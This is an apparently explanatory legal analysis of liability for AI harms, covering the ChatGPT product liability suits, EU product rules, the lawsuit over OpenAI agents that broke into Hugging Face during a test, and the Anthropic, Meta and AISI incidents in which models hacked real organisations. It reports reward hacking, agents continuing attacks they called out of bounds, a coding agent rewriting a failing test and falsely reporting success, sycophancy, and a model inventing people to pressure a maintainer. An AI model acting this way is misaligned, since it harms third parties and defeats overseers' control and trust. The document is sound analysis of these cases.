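Families and users have sued OpenAI over deaths and psychological harm that they attribute to ChatGPT. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped 12 of these cases, officially titled the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431), so that a single judge could manage them. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and warns that the request is a partisan document.

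In that request, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, and that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn users. The design defects they allege include a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, constant encouragement to keep talking and "heightened sycophancy", meaning flattery and agreement. OpenAI has publicly linked only one of these, the flattery, to a reward.

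The timing weakens even that link. The flattering update was in use for only a few days. Adam Raine, who was 16, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before its release, so it cannot have caused his death. The other four people died after OpenAI had withdrawn it, so it is at most a small part of the explanation for their deaths. The plaintiffs need evidence that other versions of GPT-4o also flattered users dangerously. Staff had been discussing flattery in GPT-4o before the update, which helps the plaintiffs slightly.

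Later complaints make more specific claims about design. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports one over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15, which alleges that ChatGPT was designed to maximise engagement. OpenAI's training records could show whether any reward used in training favoured engagement.

In another complaint, the plaintiffs propose a safer design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the case of Bowen Wan, who died in February 2026 after GPT-4o allegedly planned her withdrawal from her epilepsy medicine. Her parents' lawyers note that the Model Spec forbids reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user wants, but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. They argue that OpenAI could have prohibited prescription advice in the same way. However, a written rule's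 effect depends on the training and filters that enforce it. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the April update.

OpenAI denies the claims. In the Raine case, it argues that ChatGPT told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that it did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. In California, misuse usually defeats a strict liability claim only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. The plaintiffs can cite this as evidence that such use was foreseeable,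 though OpenAI published it three weeks after Raine died.

The cases are still at an early stage. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither that decision nor the February order addresses whether ChatGPT is defective.

### Product or service

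OpenAI's broadest defence is that strict product liability doesn't apply because ChatGPT isn't a product. Service providers are usually liable only if they were negligent. In the California cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that the company made a similar argument in a Florida federal court in October 2026, in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The following month, it asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too.

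A ruling in another Florida case favours the plaintiffs. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her son, who had used its Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal court treated the chatbot as a product for the purposes of her claims, because they focused on specific design features. The court also declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. But it was only deciding whether the case could continue, so it assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. It did not find that the chatbot was defective, and its ruling does not bind California's courts.

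Courts have also disagreed about social media. In 2023, a California court dismissed a design claim against Meta because it considered Facebook more like a service than a product. A federal court in the same state that year examined each contested function of several platforms separately. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a shift towards the second approach, in which courts ask whether a feature works like a component or safety mechanism of an ordinary product.

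That approach suits an age check or a crisis alert better than a habit of flattery, which can affect any answer and is hard to separate from what the chatbot says. A complaint about one flattering reply is close to a complaint about speech. Plaintiffs would do better to show that a particular reward made the model agree with users more often across thousands of conversations, because they would then be challenging a design choice. They need OpenAI's records to show this, and Chambers points out that even defendants who eventually win may first have to hand over internal tests and risk assessments.

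### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether people run it on their own devices or use it online. It treats the developer as the manufacturer. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and member states must write them into national law by that date. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026, before the new rules apply. The rules could cover an older chatbot if a later update changed it substantially and made it riskier.

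Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but the standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a user test in which people liked a flattering model would prove little. The claimant does not have to propose a safer design. But a better version does not by itself prove a defect, so a European claimant could not rely solely on OpenAI's return to the earlier model. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes predictable misuse by children, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

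Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the European Union directive makes this easier. Someone with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the reward signals, their weights and the results of tests. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets. It must also presume a defect if

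- the developer fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

Sometimes the claimant has the records, but proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is so complex. The claimant then has to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The directive's preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

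A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The developer's own knowledge does not matter. Researchers had published studies of flattery in language models well before 2025, so a developer in OpenAI's position could not defend itself by saying it had no test for flattery. The defence is more plausible for the hospital agents that learned to hide clashing appointments in one another's books, because nobody had seen that behaviour before. It is harder to use if the flaw becomes discoverable while the developer can still update the product. Member states may also remove the defence for specific types of product when the public interest justifies it.

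### A poisoned consumer and a hacked company

Suppose that in 2027 a man in Lyon sends a newly released chatbot a photograph of some mushrooms he has picked and says he is sure they are chanterelles. The chatbot, which its developer trained partly on users' ratings, praises his skill and agrees, although the photograph shows a poisonous species. He eats the mushrooms, and they damage his kidneys.

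The directive fits his case well because he is a private person with a physical injury, and he can ask for the training records that would show whether the reward favoured agreement. The developer's best argument is that his complaint is about information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held in *KRONE-Verlag* that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed harmful health advice. The man could answer that the defect is in the software, which agrees too readily with its users. His argument seems stronger because the directive names AI systems as products, but courts have not yet decided this. A court could also reduce his compensation if eating the mushrooms was careless.

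Hugging Face would get no help from the directive even if the July intrusion had happened after the new rules took effect.

| Requirement | Man in Lyon | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is a natural person | Yes | No, it is a company |
| The directive covers the damage | Yes, an injury to health | No, the losses are leaked credentials and code and the cost of cleaning up |
| The product was on the market or in service | Yes | Mostly no, since nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased model |

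A claim under the directive could fail even if the victim were a natural person. Suppose the agents had destroyed a hobbyist's private files on one of the company's servers. The directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use for professional purposes, but the developer could still defend itself by proving that it had not placed the model on the market or put it into service. The directive defines putting into service as a product's first use in the European Union in the course of a commercial activity. A lawyer might argue that a commercial developer's test on European machines qualifies, but a test run entirely in the United States would not.

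The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. OpenAI could argue that the model with its filters switched off was no longer the product that customers used.

American strict product liability has a similar limit. It protects bystanders as well as buyers, but generally only against companies that sell or distribute the product. A developer that used the same faulty reward to train a public chatbot and an internal research model could be strictly liable for the chatbot but not for the research model. Hugging Face would have to rely mainly on negligence, unless a court accepted Weil's argument for strict liability. The directive leaves national negligence law in place, but its presumptions of defect would not help Hugging Face in a negligence claim.

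## Whether the law treats the model's act as the company's act

Hugging Face would have a simpler claim if a person had carried out the July attack. Weil points out that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable, even if it had hired, trained and instructed the employee carefully. An AI model is neither an employee nor a legal person, so this rule doesn't apply to it. Hugging Face would instead have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were careless.

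### When an employer answers for an employee

Lawyers call the rule vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The injured party has to show that the employee committed a wrong in the course of the job. Forbidding the conduct usually doesn't protect the employer. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and caused a collision. The company had ordered its drivers in writing not to race or obstruct other buses. An English court still held it liable, because the driver was trying to win passengers for his employer. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's written rules against hacking would not have protected it if the July agents had been employees.

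The rule covers only acts done as part of the job. In Weil's example, a nightclub has to pay if its bouncer is too rough with someone at the door and breaks their arm, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an act falls outside the job if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

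Reward hacking would usually fall within this limit, because the agent is trying to raise a score the developer assigned. Weil describes the July agents as using unlawful means to pursue the goal OpenAI had set for them, a top score on the test. OpenAI could object that it had asked them to exploit particular weaknesses, not to raise their scores in any way they could. But the bus company was still held liable when its driver blocked rivals, though it hadn't asked him to do that.

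Weil thinks the developer would probably not be liable if a model pursued an unintended goal it had picked up in training. For example, an agent might steal money during a test to rent a server where it can keep running after the test ends. The theft would not raise its score, so the agent resembles the bouncer who has left his post.

The distinction is hard to apply to trained systems. Training may teach a model to seek high scores for their own sake. The developer did not intend that goal, but a model pursuing it is also working toward the score it was assigned. A developer would also be less liable the further its model's aims had drifted from the job, even though such a model may be more dangerous. A court would also have to establish the model's purpose.

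Some American courts put less weight on purpose. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened valves on the dry dock holding the ship, flooding the dock. Although he was serving no purpose of the Coast Guard, Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable because damage by sailors coming back from shore leave was a characteristic risk of running a ship. A court that took this view could treat unintended goals as a characteristic risk of training AI models.

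If the law treated agents as employees, the two tests would give these results:

| What the agent does during a test | Purpose test | Characteristic-risk test |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into a company to learn how the grader works | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| Gives up on its own task and steals credentials for other agents to use in theirs | Probably liable | Developer liable |
| Steals money to keep itself running | Probably not liable | Liable if such conduct is a typical risk of training |

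Neither test currently applies. The *Restatement* classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense. An instrument cannot commit a wrong, so the company has no wrong to be vicariously liable for. The company can still be liable in ordinary negligence for using the instrument carelessly. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a panel in October 2026 that lawyers would pursue the company and not the model (Keith 2026, *Panel*).

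### Intent in computer-crime law

The main US federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Some victims can sue under it, but they must prove the same intent. Many of the July agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds and then carried on. Such notes would be strong evidence of intent against a human hacker. But a company has intentions only through its people, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

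A person can commit a crime through someone or something that cannot be guilty, for example by sending a small child to steal, but the person must intend the crime. A developer has that intent if they tell an agent to break into a rival's server, but not if the agent breaks in without being told to, as a way to raise its score. Reward hacking is therefore especially hard to fit under this rule, because by definition the designers did not intend the route the system took.

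*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on an online forum, argues that the law should treat whatever an AI model does as an act of the company running it, in both civil and criminal cases. For offences that require intent, a court would ask whether the model had it and, if so, attribute that intent to the company, even if no employee shared it.

Readers of the post objected to the criminal part of the proposal. One wrote that if his dog bit someone, he should pay the medical bills, but that it would be "deranged" to treat him as if he had bitten the victim. Another pointed out that prosecutors would be very unlikely to charge OpenAI if a human employee had carried out the July attack, so the proposal would treat companies more harshly for a model's acts than for an employee's. Both objections are persuasive against a criminal conviction, which implies guilt,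 but they have little force against a duty to pay compensation. Participants in the October panel likewise warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent had broken the law.

A federal bill would change the mental state prosecutors must prove. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend parts of the federal hacking statute to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes damage or loss by hacking. A person is reckless if they are aware of a serious risk and ignore it. If "recklessly" describes the agent's conduct, courts would have to decide what awareness means for a model, and the agent's written reasoning would be the obvious evidence.

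The bill's rule for developers is easier to apply. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI knew this in July, since it was measuring that ability. The dispute would be about which safeguards were reasonable, as in a negligence case, but Murphy says executives could also face prison.

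RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the bill to making carmakers pay when a robber uses one of their cars to get away. The comparison fits cases where a criminal directs an agent to attack someone. In July nobody had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there was no such criminal to blame. RedState also doubts that Congress will act before its current term ends. The bill was still a proposal on 9 November, when the law firm Dickinson Wright published *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

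### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, passed as AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, removes one defence for defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (statute quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

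In California, a developer can no longer argue that its agent's own choice was the real cause of the harm. The defence would otherwise have some legal basis, because courts sometimes decide that another person's deliberate act has broken the chain of causation. For example, a shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is normally not liable if the customer stabs a neighbour, and a developer could have compared its agent to the customer. Dickinson Wright considers the defence "already shaky" even without the new rule.

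Losing a defence is not the same as losing the case. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of an existing claim:

| Claim | What the plaintiff still has to prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, breach, causation and damage |
| Design defect | That the AI system is a product, that its design was defective and that the defect caused the injury |
| Unauthorised access under California's computer-crime law | That the defendant knowingly accessed a computer, or caused someone or something to access it, without permission |

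Foreseeability will be hard to separate from the forbidden defence that the AI acted on its own. In the hypothetical hospital case, the agents hid clashing appointments in a way nobody had seen before. The developer cannot argue that it owes nothing because the agents did this by themselves, but it can presumably still argue that it took reasonable care because nobody could have expected the trick. Both arguments rely on the same facts, so a judge would have to let the jury hear what the developer could have known without letting them treat the agents' independence as an excuse.

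### The suit over the Hugging Face intrusion

A lawsuit against OpenAI may test the new section. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems.

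LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing access to them, taking or using data, and introducing a "computer contaminant". The act lets owners of the affected computers or data sue, but Hugging Face has not sued and is not a party to the case. LASST therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private lawsuits over unlawful or unfair business practices.

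The central difficulty is the requirement that the act be done "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST offers two ways to meet it. LASST alleges that the agents themselves knowingly accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

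The agents' written reasoning supports the allegation about them, but the court would have to treat what they wrote as OpenAI's knowledge. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defence, but that does not mean a company knows whatever its model has written in a transcript. The complaint asserts that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", which would be ordinary law if the AI systems were agents in the legal sense.

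The allegation about employees avoids this problem but needs more evidence. Wilful blindness usually means that someone strongly suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it. LASST can cite the warnings of May and June and OpenAI's quick restart of its tests. But OpenAI says the leaders of its response had not understood what the agents were doing, which suggests they failed to notice. Employees could also have known that agents might escape again without knowing that they would enter another company's computers. LASST would need internal messages showing that somebody suspected this and chose not to look.

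The unfairness claim doesn't depend on the computer-crime law in the same way. LASST argues that OpenAI makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, and criticises it for disabling safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. A judge could find this conduct unfair without finding that anyone knew about the intrusion, so LASST might win an order against OpenAI even if it loses on the "knowingly" requirement.

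A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent at least 200 staff hours responding to an insurer's policy. The court required that the work serve the association's existing mission and not be preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that explaining AI incidents is part of LASST's normal work, so the intrusion did not divert its staff from other work.

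LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents. It also asks the court to forbid unlawful or unfair business practices, but it does not ask for damages. The first order would cover only knowing access, so it would not have prohibited the July intrusion if OpenAI did not act knowingly. A more specific order, such as one to stop a test whenever agents reach the internet, would be clearer to OpenAI and easier to enforce.

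OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the intrusion a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". News outlets had reported no ruling by late November 2026. By then, California's attorney general had also sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. No court had ruled on that suit when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

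### The argument for strict liability

Weil favours strict liability for developers. American courts already impose it for certain activities that remain dangerous even when people take care, such as blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. The owner of an escaped tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI models belongs in this category. His argument has three premises:

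1. A substantial risk remains even when the developer takes reasonable care.
2. Victims often cannot prove that the developer was careless.
3. The developer is in the best position to reduce the risk.

The warnings that OpenAI disclosed after Weil wrote make the intrusion a weaker example of risk that remains despite care, because better care might have prevented it. But several experiments also support the premise. In them, instructions and penalties made models cheat less but didn't stop them altogether.

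In the invented hacking test used earlier to explain the Hand formula, reasonable care required only one monitor, which left a 0.4 percent chance of a $30 million break-in. This risk costs outsiders an average of 0.004 × $30 million = $120,000 per test. A developer with one monitor pays nothing under negligence law, so the victims bear the loss, but under strict liability the developer bears it.

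This changes which tests are worth running. Suppose a test is worth $90,000 to the developer after all its other costs. Under negligence law, the developer runs the test and gains $90,000. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $30,000, so it cancels the test or finds a cheaper way to reduce the danger, such as removing impossible tasks. The economist Steven Shavell made the general argument in 1980 that negligence law encourages people to be careful when they do something dangerous but doesn't discourage them from doing it too often.

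Carelessness is hard to prove because the evidence is mostly in the developer's files and there is no settled standard to compare it with. A comment on the forum post adds that negligence law can discourage developers from looking for danger. If a developer reads its training records and finds agents breaking out of their sandboxes, it creates evidence that a plaintiff could use against it. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for a break-in whether or not it had been careless, so it gains less by not looking.

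Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove fault but still has to show who caused the harm. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack without identifying the model behind them, and learned who was responsible only with OpenAI's help.

The third premise, control over the risk, clearly holds for the July case because OpenAI chose the rewards, the tasks, the isolation and the number of agents. It is less convincing when a customer gives an agent access to sensitive systems, or when somebody has altered a downloadable model. Under the forum post's proposal, whoever runs the model would be liable. If Google ran Kimi, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own hardware, Google would be liable for the harm it caused. This would put pressure on the party that can limit the agent's access, but not on the party that chose its rewards.

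### Lost innovation and unclear boundaries

Critics object that strict liability would slow useful work. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) makes this objection to an earlier Hawley bill that would have classed AI systems as products, arguing that developers would spend time and money on safety that could otherwise maintain the American lead in AI. That bill required developers to take reasonable care, so the objection applies to ordinary negligence too. The objection also leaves out the losses that victims still bear when the developer doesn't have to pay for them.

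The objection is stronger when a test also benefits people other than the developer. Suppose the hacking test that is worth $90,000 to the developer also produces safety knowledge worth $200,000 to everyone else. The total benefit of $290,000 exceeds the $120,000 risk, but under strict liability the developer still cancels the test. This concern is realistic because OpenAI ran the July test to find out how dangerous its models were. A government could help pay for tests whose results developers share.

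It is also unclear which activities strict liability should cover. Courts usually reserve it for uncommon activities with a high risk of physical harm, but millions of people use AI every day, and Hugging Face lost data and working time. Weil could answer that training the most advanced models is uncommon, like keeping tigers, because only a few companies do it. But a model that helps with spelling isn't dangerous merely because it is advanced.

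The traditional rules for domestic animals suggest a narrower boundary. Dog owners were strictly liable only once they had reason to know that their dog was unusually dangerous, for instance because it had already bitten someone. A similar rule for AI could apply to models that have already broken out of a test or shown that they can hack. However, this rule would again give developers an incentive not to investigate, because they could avoid strict liability by never learning what their models had done.

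As Weil describes them, bills in Rhode Island and New York cover conduct by an AI system that would be a civil wrong if a human had done it. If neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was careless about it, the developer is liable, however careful it was. The bills do not use the purpose test that applies to employees. A developer would therefore be liable whether its agent stole money to keep itself running or broke into a company to raise its score.

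This rule would help the victims in the hypothetical cases of reward hacking. A human clerk who made up allergen information for an empty file would be negligent, so the developer would have to pay the diner who fell ill, unless the wholesaler had been careless. The developer would also be liable if agents hid hospital appointments, even if nobody could have foreseen that they would. But if an agent misread a smudged label that a careful clerk would also have misread, nobody would be liable. Comparing agents to human clerks is less useful for conduct with no close human equivalent, such as 700 agents sharing discoveries within minutes.

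Both state bills were still proposals in July 2026, when Weil was urging state legislatures and Congress to adopt their principle. Both would be hard to reconcile with the federal approach. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley, who supports strict developer liability, disagrees with much of his party and with the White House, which prefers voluntary commitments.

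### Harms larger than the developer

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. If a harm of size *L* happens with probability *P*, and the developer can pay at most *A*, its average payment is

P × min(L, A),

where min(L, A) means the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's tests carry a 1 in 50,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and that the developer can pay $100 billion. The average loss is $20 million, but the developer's average payment is only $2 million. It therefore has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, even under strict liability.

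*Compulsory insurance* would make more money available. Weil wants developers to carry it from when they start using a model internally, or earlier, because the July intrusion happened during internal testing. An insurer could also inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more for dangerous tests. But insurers have little experience pricing this risk, and some harms may be too large to cover or could strike many customers at once.

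The October panel discussed a precedent from nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators of American reactors must buy private insurance for each site, currently about $500 million. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. But the act also caps what the industry owes, so victims or taxpayers would bear the cost of anything larger.

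*Punitive damages*, which courts award on top of compensation, could cover part of the rest. A bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe, so Weil would collect the money after smaller incidents, in proportion to the uninsurable risk that the conduct created. If *p* is the chance of a modest break-in, *P* the chance of a catastrophe and *U* the part of the catastrophic loss that nobody can pay, the extra award after each modest break-in should be

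U × P / p.

Suppose the developer in the example also has $50 billion of insurance, which leaves $850 billion uncovered. If the chance of a modest break-in is 2 percent, it is 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe, so the award should be one-thousandth of the uncovered amount, or $850 million.

| Source of payment | Average payment per set of tests | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own $100 billion | $2 million | $2 million |
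| Compulsory insurance of $50 billion | $1 million | $3 million |
| Punitive award of $850 million after each modest break-in | $17 million | $20 million |

The total now equals the average loss, but American courts would probably not make such an award. California requires clear proof of malice, oppression or fraud before a jury can award punitive damages, so a plaintiff who cannot prove even carelessness could not get them. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the modest break-in caused $30 million of damage, an $850 million award would be about 28 times the compensation. Nobody knows the true ratio of small incidents to catastrophes, either. If catastrophes were ten times rarer than in the example, the right award would be $85 million.

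*No-fault compensation funds* pay victims without a lawsuit. Since the 1980s, the United States has taxed each dose of certain vaccines and used the money to compensate people injured by them. An AI fund could collect a levy from developers and pay anyone who showed that an AI agent had harmed them. Victims would get money sooner and would not need the developer's training records. But if every developer paid the same levy, a developer would save nothing by being careful. The levy would have to rise with the danger, for example with the number of escapes in a developer's tests, and developers might then hide escapes.

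A fund could also pay when nobody can identify the developer. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that California knew whom to sue over Hugging Face because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays for it from a digital wallet that only the agent controls. Nobody has documented such an agent yet. If one did harm, vicarious liability, strict liability and compulsory insurance would not help a victim who could not find out who had trained it or set it running.

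## Dividing responsibility among developer, evaluator and deployer

Victims can often identify several parties that contributed to a harm, and a court then has to decide how much responsibility each bears. In a hypothetical case, a logistics company stores vaccines for a chain of clinics and asks a coding agent to update the software that controls its refrigerators. The update contains a fault that makes one of the software's tests fail repeatedly. The agent can't fix the fault, so it rewrites the test to accept the wrong temperature and reports that every test has passed. The company installs the update, and $1 million worth of the clinics' vaccines spoil.

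During training, the developer rewarded the agent for passing tests, and the developer's records showed agents rewriting those tests. An outside evaluator assured customers that the agent did not alter tests, but had tried it only on faults the agent could fix. The logistics company that deployed the agent let it edit the tests and did not review its changes.

### Three ways to divide responsibility

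A court could divide responsibility by how much each party's conduct raised the chance of harm. It could instead ask who chose the thing that was faulty, or who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this last test central to the economics of accidents in 1970.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of spoiled vaccines was 5 percent.

| Party | Precaution | Chance of harm with it | Cost |
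|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Correct the reward | 1% | $500,000 |
| Evaluator | Try the agent on faults it can't fix, and report the results | 3% | $20,000 |
| Deployer | Stop the agent from editing tests | 0.5% | $100 |

The three principles give conflicting answers in this case. Only the developer controlled the reward, but the deployer's precaution would have reduced the risk the most, by 4.5 percentage points against 4 for the developer's, and was by far the cheapest. The deployer's precaution is no longer the cheapest if the agent has 10,000 customers, because together they would spend $1,000,000 on locking their tests, while the developer could protect them all for $500,000.

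The deployer's precaution was also cheap only for a company that knew it was needed. The developer warned no one, even though it knew that agents rewrote tests, so it is hard to fault the deployer for most of the loss. A jury that gave most weight to control and knowledge might assign 60 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the evaluator, 10 percent to the deployer and none to the clinics. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that liability rules must allow for such differences in control, and contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using AI.

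### Open internet connections in outside tests

The evaluator in the vaccine case gave a false assurance. Evaluators can also cause harm directly, by losing control of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. The company began the search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, and found that three of its own models had broken into real organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in test environments built by Irregular, an Israeli testing firm.

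In each test, the model had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a flag. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it the same network address as another machine. It then broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information.
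- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. It did so in four separate runs, and in at least one of them it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
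- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says neither knew the connection was open. It concedes that both could have checked the connection beforehand and read the logs more carefully. It planned its repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

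In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepts that it missed the match between the fictional company's name and a real web domain, and says it left internet access on unintentionally. According to Irregular, all its customers' disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. Anthropic, however, says that its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Both accounts could be partly right, since one badly configured network can serve several scenarios, and the models in the January incident and in the research model's run got out by the same path. But the matching name explains only the attack by Opus 4.7.

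The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins either. Irregular explains that such behaviour occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that a hacking test is full of activity that looks suspicious. This is a fair explanation of why reviewers missed the attacks in the transcripts, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked whether the test machines could reach the internet, which takes a few seconds and requires no transcripts.

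Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had inadvertently given a model internet access. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said it also changed the victim's internal systems. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questions whether Meta's own safeguards were adequate, including its rules for authorising tests with reduced protections. This is a good question because, although Irregular may have left the connection open, Meta decided to have its model tested and could have asked for proof that the test was sealed.

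### The AISI tests

The UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on a hacking challenge in late July. AISI deliberately left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

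In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI had far more control over this test than Meta had over Irregular's. It acknowledges that its design choices helped enable the behaviour, and that it didn't reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. But AISI didn't train the models, and most of the 122 runs went as intended under the same permissive conditions, so the models' developers share the responsibility.

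### Was it reward hacking?

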